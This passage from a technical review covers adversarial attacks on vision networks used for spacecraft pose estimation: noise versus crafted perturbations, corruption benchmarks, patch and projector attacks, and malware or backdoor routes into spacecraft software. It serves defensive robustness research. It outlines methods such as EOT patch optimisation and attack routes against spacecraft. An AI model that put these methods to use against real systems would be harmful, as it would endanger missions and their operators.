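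With four pixels, this is only a factor of two. The weights 12, −8, 6 and −14 have a norm of about 21, and changing every pixel by 0.01 gives a change of length 0.02. A crafted change of that length can move the range estimate by 0.42 m, while a random one typically moves it by 0.21 m. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. If ‖w‖ and ρ stayed the same, the crafted change would still move the estimate by 0.42 m, but a random one would typically move it by about 1 mm. For a square greyscale crop, √d is the width in pixels, or 448 for the 448 × 448 crops that some spacecraft networks use.

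The gap is similar under an L∞ budget. If every pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the output typically moves by ε‖w‖₂, whereas FGSM moves it by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The FGSM shift is √d times larger when all the weights have the same size, and the ratio is smaller when a few pixels have most of the weight. For normally distributed weights, the ratio is about 0.8√d, or 310 for the colour image.

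Running more noise trials hardly helps, because the chance that a random change to the colour image has even a tenth of the effect of the crafted change is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

### The same gap in neural networks

The outputs of neural networks are not linear, but *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that a similar gap exists if the network's decision boundary is flat enough. The decision boundary is the surface, in the space of all possible images, at which the network's label changes. Let r* be the smallest change that takes an image across it, and let r_S be the smallest change that does so using only combinations of m randomly chosen directions. When m = 1, the direction is random and only the size of the change can be adjusted. When m = d, the number of dimensions of the image space, any change is allowed, so r_S equals r*. The paper calls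 the cases in between "semi-random".

For a linear classifier, they showed that

√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · ‖r*‖ ≤ ‖r_S‖ ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · ‖r*‖

with probability above 1 − 2(L + 1)p, where L is the number of categories and p is a small number fixed in advance. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and p but not on the size of the image. With p = 0.05, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3 once m reaches 250, so r_S is very nearly √(d/m) times as long as r*. The range is much wider for m = 1, because a single random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary and take a very long time to reach it.

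A curved boundary requires an extra condition. At each point on the boundary, Fawzi and colleagues fit the largest ball that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and they do this on both sides. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius they find anywhere on the boundary. For every competing category whose boundary is near the image, at a distance r, the theorem requires

κ·r ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d).

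If this holds, the inequality above still applies, but with slightly looser constants of 0.875 on the left and 1.45 on the right, and the probability becomes 1 − 4(L + 2)p. Flatness matters because a random change has to go much further than a crafted one to cross the boundary. Over that distance, even a slight curve can bring the boundary much closer or prevent the random change from ever reaching it.

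For a single random direction in the colour image, the condition requires the smallest ball to have a radius at least 750,000 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Because curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, Fawzi and colleagues instead plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three classifiers. The boundaries looked nearly flat except where those of different categories met. This is some evidence that the condition holds, but a few flat slices do not prove that the whole boundary is flat.

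Their direct test of the prediction is more convincing. They searched for the smallest semi-random changes to 1,000 images for each of four classifiers and compared the lengths with the predicted √(d/m)·‖r*‖. The average ratio of measured to predicted length was between 1.00 and 1.10 for every classifier and every value of m tested, the smallest being 1% of d. The classifiers are old, and the test did not include the purely random case, m = 1.

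The semi-random result also shows that an attacker needs little freedom. If m is 1% of d, the smallest successful change is only about 10 times as long as the smallest unrestricted one, and may still be too small to see. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this by allowing only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", placed at different positions and sizes. They had about one such pattern for every 228 dimensions, but one combination still made a network label a photograph "Pineapple", even though the altered photograph looked the same as the original.

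### What failures in noise reveal

Noise tests still provide some information about crafted inputs. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows how close the nearest failure must be if a network fails on a given share of noisy images.

They used Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The total length of the noise is about σ√d, so it grows with the size of the image. The effect on a linear output does not grow with d, because it has a standard deviation of σ‖w‖ whatever the number of pixels. If the nearest failure is a distance D from the clean image, the output has to move by D‖w‖ to reach it. The fraction of noisy images that fail is then

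μ = Φ(−D/σ), which rearranges to D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t.

If σ is 0.1 and 1% of noisy images fail, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest failure is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the clean image. The noise in a 224 × 224 colour image has a typical length of about 39, so the crafted change needed to reach that failure is roughly 170 times shorter than the noise. In CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, the typical noise length is 5.54, and the crafted change is 24 times shorter.

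That formula is exact only for a linear model. For any other model, Ford and colleagues used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If the model fails on a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is less than half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest image on which the model fails is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). In the example above, at least half of the noisy copies either cause a failure or lie within 0.23 of an image that does.

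The theorem makes no assumption about the network. The limit matches the linear formula because no other boundary shape with the same failure rate keeps the median noisy copy farther from a failure than a flat one does. The limit still holds if software clips each pixel to between 0 and 1, because clipping never moves two images farther apart. However, the limit applies to the distance from the noisy copies, not from the clean image.

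Reducing the failure rate raises this limit very slowly. The table uses σ = 0.1. It also gives the number of noisy copies a tester would have to try without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than the one listed.

| Failure rate in noise | Median distance to a failure, at most | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 | 3,000 |
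| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | 3 billion |

Even if only one in a billion noisy copies of the colour image caused a failure, half of the copies would lie within a distance of 0.60 of an image that does. That distance is about 1/65 of the length of the noise.

These distances are upper limits, and the nearest failure may be much closer. A region of failing images can lie beside the clean image and still be so small that noise almost never lands in it. In an example from Ford and colleagues, noise with σ = 0.08 caused a network to label a photograph of a panda "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of trials, and the linear formula predicted a failure at a distance of 0.246. A PGD attack aimed at the same wrong label found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong label found one at only 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

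Across several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, the distances PGD found were mostly close to the linear prediction. Ford and colleagues concluded that crafted failures are no closer than the networks' mistakes on noisy images would suggest, and that robust networks would need to make almost no such mistakes. This is difficult to achieve. One network they trained on noisy images with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of new noisy images.

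Robustness to crafted inputs does not guarantee robustness to random corruption either. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, trained to resist small L∞ attacks, was 78.2% accurate under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under noise that blackened random pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. The network had apparently learned to round each pixel towards black or white, which removes small changes but makes its output highly nonlinear.

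### Counting a pose error as a failure

Fawzi et al. and Ford et al. studied classifiers, but their arguments can also apply to pose estimation. Noise does not move the target, so every noisy copy of a frame has the same true pose. A copy fails if the estimate's position or attitude error exceeds the pose tolerance. The isoperimetric inequality holds for any set of failing images, so it applies unchanged whether the system regresses the pose directly or uses keypoints and PnP.

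The flat-boundary theorem takes more care to apply. For a range estimate, the boundary consists of all images whose range error exactly equals the tolerance. Because the estimate can be too long or too short, the boundary has two surfaces, with the acceptable images between them. Only a small ball fits in that gap, which makes κ large even if both surfaces are flat. Treating "too long" and "too short" as separate categories solves this, because the theorem applies to the boundary with each category separately. In keypoint systems, however, choosing the highest heatmap cell and discarding keypoints with RANSAC can make the pose jump, so the boundary may lack the smoothness the theorem requires.

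This example shows how much a noise test can miss. Suppose a network estimates range from a 448 × 448 greyscale crop, with a tolerance of 0.3 m, and the estimate is close to linear around one particular image. A tester adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02, which is about 5 of the 255 brightness steps. The estimates scatter around the true range with a standard deviation of 0.05 m. A failure would need an error of more than six standard deviations, which happens about once in 500 million trials. A test with 10,000 noisy images would almost certainly find no failures.

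However, the same test also shows how small a crafted change can cause a failure. The scatter of 0.05 m equals σ‖w‖, so ‖w‖ is 2.5 m, and a crafted change of length 0.3/2.5 = 0.12 is enough. The noise has a length of about 9, 75 times as long. Digital images can store only whole brightness steps, so a real attacker would need a somewhat longer change. If all the weights had the same size, changing about 13,700 pixels (7% of the crop) by one step each would be enough.

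More generally, if noise of standard deviation σ gives an unbiased linear estimator's output a standard deviation of s, and the tolerance is τ, a crafted change of length στ/s can make the estimator fail. Testers who record only whether each noisy image failed discard the scatter needed to calculate this length. For a real network the formula gives only a rough estimate, because the output may not change linearly all the way to the tolerance, so finding an actual failure requires an attack such as PGD.

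### What corruption benchmarks have measured

Noise is only one kind of corruption. ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2018, applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include several types of noise and blur, weather effects such as fog and frost, and digital effects such as reduced contrast and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for the small photographs in CIFAR-10.

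Ford and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C to compare an ordinary network, a network trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and a network trained on images altered by PGD (adversarial training). The table gives the percentage of images each network classified correctly, averaged over the five severities.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Training with noise (σ = 0.1) | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
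| Shot noise | 59.3 | 91.8 | 82.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 81.5 | 68.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 74.2 | 82.1 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 71.6 | 80.5 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 58.9 | 77.0 |
| Overall | 76.3 | 81.2 | 80.9 |

Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy on noise. It also improved accuracy a lot on glass blur and less on Gaussian blur, but slightly reduced it on defocus and motion blur. It made the network much less accurate on fog and contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the ordinary network was 85.7% accurate, the adversarially trained network 55.3%, and the network trained with noise 19.4%. The overall scores of the two specially trained networks differ by only 0.3 points, although one is 18 points better than the other on contrast.

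The losses on contrast are a concern for adversarial training on spacecraft, where lighting can leave most of a target in black shadow. Ford and colleagues tested only classifiers of everyday photographs, so a pose network might behave differently.

Small details of the test can also change the result. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier with noise and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. It was 57% accurate when their software added the noise directly, but 10% accurate on the benchmark's own files, which contain the same type of noise but are compressed as JPEGs. People can barely see the difference between the two versions. The compression was not meant to mislead the network, so this is a failure of corruption robustness, but it shows how sharply a network's accuracy can drop after a subtle change that its training did not include.

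Robustness does not transfer reliably even from one random corruption to another. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained networks on random changes measured by different norms. With normal training on the 100-category dataset CIFAR-100, one network had an average error rate of 51.3% across 19 corruptions. Training it with strong random L2 changes reduced this to 46.3%, but the improvement came entirely from the four noise corruptions. The error rate on the other 15 barely changed, from 46.2% to 46.4%. Training with a mixture of norms worked better, reducing the error rate to 39.3% across all 19 corruptions and 41.8% across the 15 non-noise corruptions.

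Siedel and colleagues also found that random changes too small to notice raised the ordinary network's error rate from 23.2% to about 26%, a relative increase of 12.4%, averaged over six types of change. The AutoAttack results showed that crafted changes are far more damaging.

These experiments date from 2019 and 2023 and mostly use small networks and images, so the exact percentages may not hold for the large vision transformers in current spacecraft research. The √d argument depends only on how many pixel values a network takes in and how close to linear it is around a given image, not on the network's age or design.

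Ford and colleagues tested several published defences already known to work only through gradient masking, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. A noise test can therefore expose such a defence early, with much less effort than a thorough attack. The test is not conclusive on its own, because the handwritten-digit network did badly in noise but still resisted small attacks.

### The domain gap in spacecraft pose estimation

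Spacecraft researchers study a form of corruption robustness when they measure the domain gap between synthetic training images and laboratory photographs, which differ in lighting, surface textures and camera noise. The SPEED+ dataset has 59,960 synthetic images, with 80% for training and 20% for validation. It also has 6,740 lightbox and 2,791 sunlamp photographs from a robotic testbed at Stanford University, where calibration provides the true pose for each photograph. Because the calibration is imperfect, the official scoring counts attitude errors below 0.169° and position errors below about 0.2% of the distance as zero.

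Park and D'Amico (2024), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, used SPEED+ to develop SPNv3, a family of keypoint networks for the limited processors on spacecraft. In one set of tests, a small version using 448 × 448 pixel crops had a mean attitude error of 0.47° on synthetic validation images, 3.16° on lightbox images and 4.53° on sunlamp images. On 25 photographs of the real Tango, taken in orbit during the PRISMA mission, the mean error was 1.78°.

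Park and D'Amico's results show that tolerance of simple corruptions may not be enough even for natural images. Their basic training included random blur, noise, changes in brightness and contrast, and artificial solar flares. With those alone, a small version of the network had an error of 0.64° on synthetic images but 36.45° on the flight photographs. They then added style augmentation, which gives each training image a random artistic texture so that the network relies less on surface appearance. The flight error fell to 2.40°, while the synthetic error rose slightly to 0.69°. The exact size of this improvement is uncertain because there were only 25 flight photographs, but sunlamp errors also fell, from 13.18° to 9.80°.

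Another approach varies the target's appearance in three dimensions. In *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations*, Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2026) used a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns an object's shape and appearance from images and can then render new views of it. For each of 48,000 poses, they rendered 64 versions with different lighting and colours but the same geometry. They trained SPNv2, the predecessor of SPNv3, on these images.

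The table compares mean attitude errors for networks that learned only from synthetic images or from NeRF renderings based on them.

| Network | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| SPNv2, standard training (Legrand and colleagues) | 8.90° | 14.56° |
| SPNv2, with NeRF images (Legrand and colleagues) | 6.75° | 8.96° |
| SPNv3, small version (Park and D'Amico) | 3.16° | 4.53° |
| Best configuration of Church and Nikolian | 1.17° | 1.56° |

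The comparison is only approximate. Park and D'Amico cropped their test images using the target's true position, as Church and Nikolian did, and the networks differ greatly in size. With the NeRF images, the mean position error on lightbox rose slightly, from 23.0 to 24.4 cm. Even so, the domain gap on this dataset has clearly narrowed.

None of these three papers reports a test with crafted inputs. Park and D'Amico mention that winners of a pose estimation competition used "adversarial training", which can be mistaken for training on attacked images. The term here refers to a second network that is trained to detect whether a prediction came from a synthetic image or a laboratory photograph. The pose network learns to make the two indistinguishable, which helps it handle new lighting, but it never trains on attacked images. The attacks by Khadka and colleagues show that tests with crafted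 inputs are possible.

Ford and colleagues' formula also cannot convert a domain-gap result into a distance to the nearest failure. The formula requires the failure rate among noisy copies of the same image, but the low failure rate of Church and Nikolian's best configuration was measured on photographs with different poses and lighting. A network could do well on every photograph in SPEED+ even if a very small change to any of them would make it fail.

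Safeguards developed for natural failures may have the same weakness. Church and Nikolian used the heights of the heatmap peaks to measure confidence, and found that they were much lower when the attitude estimate was badly wrong. In one of their smaller models, median confidence on lightbox was 0.90 for good estimates and 0.39 for those with attitude errors above 30°. Rejecting the least confident 2% of frames cut the rate of such errors from 0.43% to 0.09% on lightbox and from 0.47% to 0.07% on sunlamp. Rejecting 10% removed them all. However, an attack that raises the heatmap peaks at the wrong locations could give false keypoints the same confidence as real ones, and the filter would then accept the frame.

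## How a crafted input could reach an aerospace camera or its data

Most of the attacks described so far assume the attacker can set the value of every pixel. On a real mission, the attacker would first need a way to get the crafted change into the image. The table lists five routes, starting with those that need the least access to the victim's systems.

| Route | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know |
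|---|---|---|
| Markings or objects in the scene | The target's surface, or something near it | How the pattern will look to the camera, and the network or a similar one |
| Projected or reflected light | A light source with a clear line to the target | The same, plus where the target and the chaser are at each moment |
| The sensor | The camera, or a light source that it can see | Very little to blind the camera, but much more to create a chosen pattern |
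| Image data on board | Software between the camera and the network | The image format, and the network's weights for a white-box attack |
| The model or its training data | The developer's or operator's ground systems | How the team trains the network or uploads its weights |

For spacecraft, the physical routes may still be the hardest, because hardly anyone can reach a satellite after launch.

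### Patterns that work from many viewpoints

A pattern computed for one exact image often stops working when the camera moves slightly or the light changes. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method to overcome this, expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a pattern for many viewing conditions at once.

The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations and changes in distance or brightness. Each transformation t turns the pattern x′ into an image t(x′) that the network might receive. EOT then searches for the pattern that maximises

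E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ·E[d(t(x′), t(x))],

where E is the average over transformations drawn from T, and P is the probability that the network gives to y, a wrong category chosen by the attacker. The second term measures how different the new pattern looks from the original, x, and λ sets how heavily the attack penalises that difference. Software cannot average over every possible view, so it draws a random sample at each gradient step.

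For a solid object, the transformation includes rendering. Athalye and colleagues used a simple renderer in which each rendered pixel is a weighted sum of pixels from the object's surface texture, plus a constant. The transformation is therefore t(x) = Mx + b, where x is the texture and the renderer calculates M and b for each pose. Gradients can pass back through M to the texture. Each step averaged over 40 views, at least eight of them new.

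Athalye and colleagues computed 200 textures for ten digital objects. On average, the network chose the attacker's category in 83.4% of random views, although success varied widely between textures. They then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82% of its photographs and got it right in 2%. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59% and got it right in 10%. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

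Athalye and colleagues optimised for any rotation and a fourfold range of brightness, but their longest camera distance was only 1.2 times the shortest. They point out that a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the pattern. The pattern is also not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range.

An attacker could adapt EOT to a pose estimator by replacing log P with the pose error divided by the tolerance. However, errors that point in different directions from frame to frame may partly cancel in the navigation filter, so the attacker would want a consistent error, such as an overestimate of the range in every view. This is probably harder than causing a wrong label. The label "rifle" can stay the same from every side of the turtle, but the true pose changes with every view, so the false pose has to change with it.

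### Differentiable rendering

A differentiable renderer calculates how each pixel of a rendered image would change if the scene changed slightly. An attacker can use this to pass gradients from the network back to a surface in a realistic scene, accounting for effects that simple renderers leave out, such as shadows and light bouncing between surfaces.

Nder and Hedna (2025), in *Feasibility of Simulated Adversarial Patch Attacks on Cargo Occupancy Estimation Systems*, used the Mitsuba 3 renderer to simulate attacks on a network that classifies lorry trailers as empty, medium or full. They assumed the attacker knows the network's weights and can place a printed patch inside the trailer, but cannot move the camera or alter the training data.

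At each step, their software picked a simulated trailer and traced rays from the camera to find visible surfaces. It discarded places that the camera would see at too shallow an angle and put the patch on one of the remaining ones. It then rendered the scene, ran the network and used the gradient to adjust the patch. For comparison, Nder and Hedna also optimised patches in 2D, pasting them onto finished images in the correct perspective but without shadows or obstructions.

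The patches optimised in 3D made empty trailers look full in 84.94% of cases, compared with 26.51% for the 2D patches. Making full trailers look empty was harder, and succeeded in 30.32% of cases with the 3D patches and 10.11% with the 2D patches.

Nder and Hedna ran the whole study in simulation and tested no printed patches. They also report no results for a patch with a random pattern, so some of the empty trailers may have looked full simply because the patch resembled cargo, whatever its pattern.

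Engineers who train a pose network on renderings already have a computer model of the target, so they could test patches in a similar way. They would need a renderer that provides gradients, and realistic models of the target's surfaces, the camera and the sunlight.

### Patches against aerial detectors

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, compared computed patches with random ones and tested ten networks that detect aircraft in images taken from above. Pose estimation relies on a detector to find the target, so a similar patch could disrupt every later step.

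They computed each patch by minimising

L = L_obj + 2.5·L_tv + 0.01·L_nps.

L_obj is the detector's average confidence in the objects it finds, so lowering it hides aircraft. L_tv penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not capture, and L_nps penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The software scaled each patch to the aircraft's size and randomly varied the patch's rotation, lighting and noise, much as EOT does.

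The table shows results for six of the detectors, each tested with a patch computed against that same detector. The scores are average precision, which combines how many aircraft a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. Lian and colleagues counted each detector's results on unaltered images as 100%.

| Detector | Random patch on aircraft | Computed patch on aircraft | Computed patch beside aircraft |
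|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.19% | 6.33% | 20.72% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.09% | 59.24% | 64.50% |
| YOLOv5n | 94.88% | 83.94% | 39.41% |
| YOLOv5x | 96.60% | 73.90% | 62.65% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.42% | 32.90% | 30.27% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.05% | 73.61% | 57.91% |

The random patches reduced most detectors' performance only slightly, so covering part of the aircraft explains only a small part of the loss. For seven of the ten detectors, a computed patch worked better beside the aircraft than on it. An attacker may therefore not need to touch the object being detected.

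Patches also transferred unevenly between detectors. The on-aircraft patch computed against YOLOv5x reduced YOLOv2's score to 8.71%, but the one computed against YOLOv2 left YOLOv5x at 78.44%. Knowing a detector's weights did not guarantee the strongest attack. On YOLOv5n, the patch computed against YOLOv3 did more damage than the one computed against YOLOv5n itself, reducing the detector's score to 75.36%. The optimisation had therefore missed stronger patches, so these scores may overstate how robust the detectors are.

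Lian and colleagues also photographed their patches, pasted the photographed patches into aerial images, and tried patches with model aircraft at several angles and distances. They give examples from these physical trials but no overall success rate.

### The projector experiment

A projector can put a pattern on a target without anyone touching it. Researchers at City, University of London tested this in a project for the European Space Agency (ESA).

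*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (Wang, Aouf and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's laboratory. The target was a one-ninth-scale mock-up of the satellite Jason-1. A robot arm moved a camera along a straight line in front of the mock-up, while a motion-capture system recorded the true positions of the camera and mock-up. The team collected three sets of 750 images at distances between 3.1 and 1.0 m, equivalent to about 51 to 17 m at full scale. Software replaced the background with black and shrank the images from 1920 × 1080 to 480 × 270 pixels. A direct-regression network trained on synthetic images of the mock-up then estimated the pose.

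At first, Wang and colleagues altered the images digitally with FGSM. A second network, the detector, classified each image as attacked or not based on the pose network's internal behaviour. It was right for 100% of images at budgets of 0.1 and above on the 0-to-1 scale, 98.44% at 0.05 and 90.44% at 0.01. They give an overall average of 96.29%, although the five rates they list average 97.8%. They wrote that they had not yet explored how to carry out such an attack physically.

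ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024) summarises the project's final experiment, in which the team computed an FGSM perturbation and projected it onto the target. The detector's average rate of correct detection fell to 80%. The researchers suggest that this could be due to the lighting conditions, the source and direction of the light, and the way the camera's firmware resizes and normalises images. Each of these can change the pattern before it reaches the network. The detector that Wang and colleagues describe was trained on digitally altered synthetic images, which probably didn't include patterns distorted in these ways.

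The 80% is the detector's success rate, not the attack's. ESA gives no pose error for the projected patterns, so it is unclear how much they misled the pose network. If the projector and camera weakened a pattern, it could be both harder to detect and less harmful. ESA also does not give the number of images or the proportion that were attacked. If the rate is the share of all images classified correctly, a detector that flagged every image would score 80% on a set where 80% were attacked.

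The digital results are easy to mistake for physical ones. *Protecting AI-guided spacecraft from cyber threats*, a Research Plus summary for general readers, reports a detection accuracy of 96.3% on real-world images. These were real photographs that the team altered digitally.

A projector cannot reproduce most FGSM patterns exactly, because they darken some pixels and a projector can only add light. It also cannot light the empty space behind a satellite, where a digital attack can still change pixels.

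### Interference with the camera

An attacker could also interfere with the camera directly. SPARTA, a catalogue of attack techniques against spacecraft maintained by the Aerospace Corporation, lists lasers on the ground or in space that can dazzle or blind optical sensors. Such an attack requires almost no knowledge of the neural network. However, a dazzled camera loses its view of the target, which is a different failure from estimating a plausible but wrong pose from a clear image. Corruption tests with strong glare therefore resemble this threat more closely than tests with crafted pixels.

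An attacker who wanted to add a chosen pattern at the sensor would probably need to reach the camera before launch. Lian and colleagues mention an earlier attack on a driving system in which a translucent patch on the lens stopped the network from detecting traffic signs. Such a patch stays in the same part of the frame as the target moves, so it would have to work much like a universal perturbation.

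### What orbit does to a physical attack

Sunlight makes projection difficult. Near the Earth, it delivers about 1,361 watts per square metre. If a sunlit surface has a brightness of 128 out of 255 in the image and the camera responds linearly, raising that brightness by 8 steps would take about 85 watts of similar light per square metre. The same change in shadow would take just as much light at the same exposure, but the camera would probably use a longer exposure in the Earth's shadow, so a weaker projector might be enough.

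Printed markings need no power, but they also depend on sunlight. A marking in black shadow is invisible, and glare from a shiny surface can wash one out. In orbit, the contrast between sunlight and shadow can far exceed the fourfold brightness range that Athalye and colleagues used.

Distance limits how much detail the camera can see. With a focal length of about 3,000 pixels, each pixel covers 1 cm of the target at 30 m. The patches in the main experiments by Lian and colleagues were 50 × 50 pixels. To show that much detail, a patch would need to be half a metre wide at 30 m, but only about 8 cm wide at 5 m. The target also appears six times larger at 5 m than at 30 m. Cropping and resizing remove much of this change in scale, but they cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

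Many dead satellites tumble. One that turns at 2° per second completes a rotation in three minutes, and a marking on a flat side panel faces the chaser for at most 90 seconds of that time. The navigation filter can use the other frames to correct its estimate. A pattern covering the whole object, like the turtle's, would stay in view as the object turned but would require far more access. A projected pattern would have to follow the moving surface and look as intended from the chaser's position, which may be some distance from the projector.

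Access may be the tightest constraint on an attacker. Adding a marking to a satellite in orbit requires a rendezvous mission, and using a projector requires a spacecraft nearby. SPARTA treats access to vantage points in orbit as a resource that an attacker has to develop. The target's builder or owner could add markings before launch, but the owner of a satellite awaiting repair or removal normally wants the approach to succeed. An owner who does not want the satellite inspected is a more plausible attacker. Even that owner might have to design the markings years before anyone trained the chaser's network, and so rely on markings designed to fool a different network also fooling the chaser's.

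Runways are easier to reach, and aircraft approach them along similar paths, so a pattern would have to work from fewer viewpoints. However, airport staff inspect runways, and aircraft usually have other instruments for landing.

### Threats to the spacecraft's software and models

The remaining routes run through computers. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, developed a taxonomy to help engineers assess them alongside the physical routes. It separates predictive AI, such as image classifiers and navigation, from generative AI, then considers six characteristics of the mission:

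- Its objectives and operating context. If a rocket used vision to land on a ship, an attacker could alter the ship's markings, while stealing the network's training data would do little to affect the landing.
- Its resource constraints. Limited processors favour small networks, which may be easier to mislead, and operators cannot quickly retrain a network in orbit.
- How and where the model learns. If engineers train it on the ground, an attacker can tamper with it before launch without ever contacting the spacecraft. If several satellites train a model together, one of them could pass on a corrupted update.
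- How the spacecraft stores the model. Solid-state drives can hold whole networks, while smaller memories may hold only settings such as thresholds. Changing a single threshold could still disable a function.
- Access to command and data handling, the subsystem that receives commands and software updates. With this access, an attacker can change or delete the model.
- How much of the model an attacker can see or query. Insiders and suppliers may leak its details, and attacks may transfer between spacecraft with models trained on similar data.

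The taxonomy is a useful checklist, but it does not include the likelihood of any of these attacks. For pose estimation, the last two characteristics largely determine whether an attacker can alter pixels directly and whether the attack would be white-box. Public datasets such as SPEED+ also make it easier to train a surrogate model for a known target.

Thummala and colleagues ran two experiments with NASA's core Flight System, an open-source framework for spacecraft software, and a NASA platform for testing AI with it. In both, they assumed that the attacker had already broken in.

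In the first, they trained a simple model on landing-sensor data from a flight of New Shepard, a suborbital rocket, to predict one component of the vehicle's change in velocity. They assumed an attacker had breached the ground systems and could rewrite the spacecraft's storage. Malware then raised the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, to between 0.5 and 0.9 and retrained the model. The mean squared error rose from close to zero, at a learning rate of 0.001, to as much as 8.8 × 10²⁵. Errors this large mean training had broken down, and a basic check on the output should catch them. Even without the malware, the error was about 3 × 10²² at a learning rate of 0.05.

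The second experiment used video from the landing of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. A network trained to find craters stood in for the rover's system for avoiding unsafe landing sites. Thummala and colleagues assumed the attacker had hidden malware on the software bus, which carries data between programs, and could intercept each frame between the camera and the network. The malware added Poisson noise by replacing each pixel with a random value whose average was the original brightness. If brightness runs from 0 to 255, a pixel with a value of 100 typically changes by about 10. The network had identified unsafe sites with more than 50% confidence, but it could no longer find the craters in the noisy frames.

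This noise was random, so the experiment tested the network's robustness to corruption rather than to crafted changes. Thummala and colleagues chose random noise for simplicity and suggest that FGSM could have done the same less visibly. Their experiment shows one way altered frames can reach a network once malware is in place.

Tampering with training can also make a physical attack easier. An attacker who can alter the training data may insert a backdoor, which makes the network behave normally until a chosen trigger appears in the image. The trigger could be a simple marking, so the attacker would not need to optimise a pattern against the finished network. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably miss the backdoor, and tests with small pixel changes could also miss it if the trigger alters the image more than those tests allow.

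### Why not falsify the pose directly?

An attacker who controls the software between the camera and the network may have much simpler options than crafting pixels. They could replace the six numbers of the pose estimate before they reach the navigation filter, or send commands to the thrusters. Neither attack requires knowledge of the network, and adversarial robustness would not prevent either. Thummala and colleagues expect attackers with access to command and data handling to prefer such direct methods to subtle ones.

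If an attacker has full control of the flight software, this objection is right that pixel-level tests are not justified, because a robust pose network adds almost no protection. The protection has to come from authentication, access controls and checks that nobody has altered the software.

The objection is weaker when the attacker's access is limited. A compromised camera unit might be able to alter images but not navigation data. This is a realistic concern because, as Thummala and colleagues note, spacecraft developers often buy components whose code they cannot inspect. A false pose may also be easier to catch if a second algorithm checks it against the images, whereas altered images might mislead both algorithms, because an attack designed for one can work on another.

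Pixel-level tests are also useful as a worst-case measure, even if nobody can alter the pixels directly. Let S be the set of changes that some physical effect can make to an image x, and let B be the set of all changes within the perturbation budget. If every change in S is also in B, then

max error over S ≤ max error over B.

A network that stays within the pose tolerance for every change in B will therefore withstand that effect, whether it comes from a faint projected pattern, a reflection or a camera fault. Showing that a network does this requires a formal proof, because an attack such as PGD may miss the worst change in B.

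Patches usually fall outside the budget B. A patch that covers 5% of a 448 × 448 pixel crop covers about 10,000 pixels. If it changes each of them by half the brightness range, its L∞ norm is 0.5 and its L2 norm is about 50. Changing every pixel in the crop by 8 brightness steps gives an L∞ norm of only 0.03 and an L2 norm of 14. A network could withstand every change of up to 8 steps and still fail when someone puts a sticker on the target. Testing for stickers requires a budget that limits the area of the change but lets the pixels inside it take any printable value, with expectation over transformation (EOT) to cover the expected views and lighting.

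A failure in a pixel-level test shows that the network has less margin than its accuracy on ordinary images suggests. It does not prove that a physical attack could cause the same failure, because the worst change in B may be impossible to produce with paint or light. Engineers can use the margin to compare networks, then use rendered or laboratory attacks to find out how much of the danger remains when a pattern has to pass through a real camera.

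## What attacks on pose estimators have shown

Attacks on spacecraft pose networks have increased pose errors in single images and made a simulated chaser miss its stopping point. These experiments show that the danger exists, but not how large it is, because most of them used digital images and fairly small networks, and the most detailed one used a weak attack.

### An early comparison of three attacks

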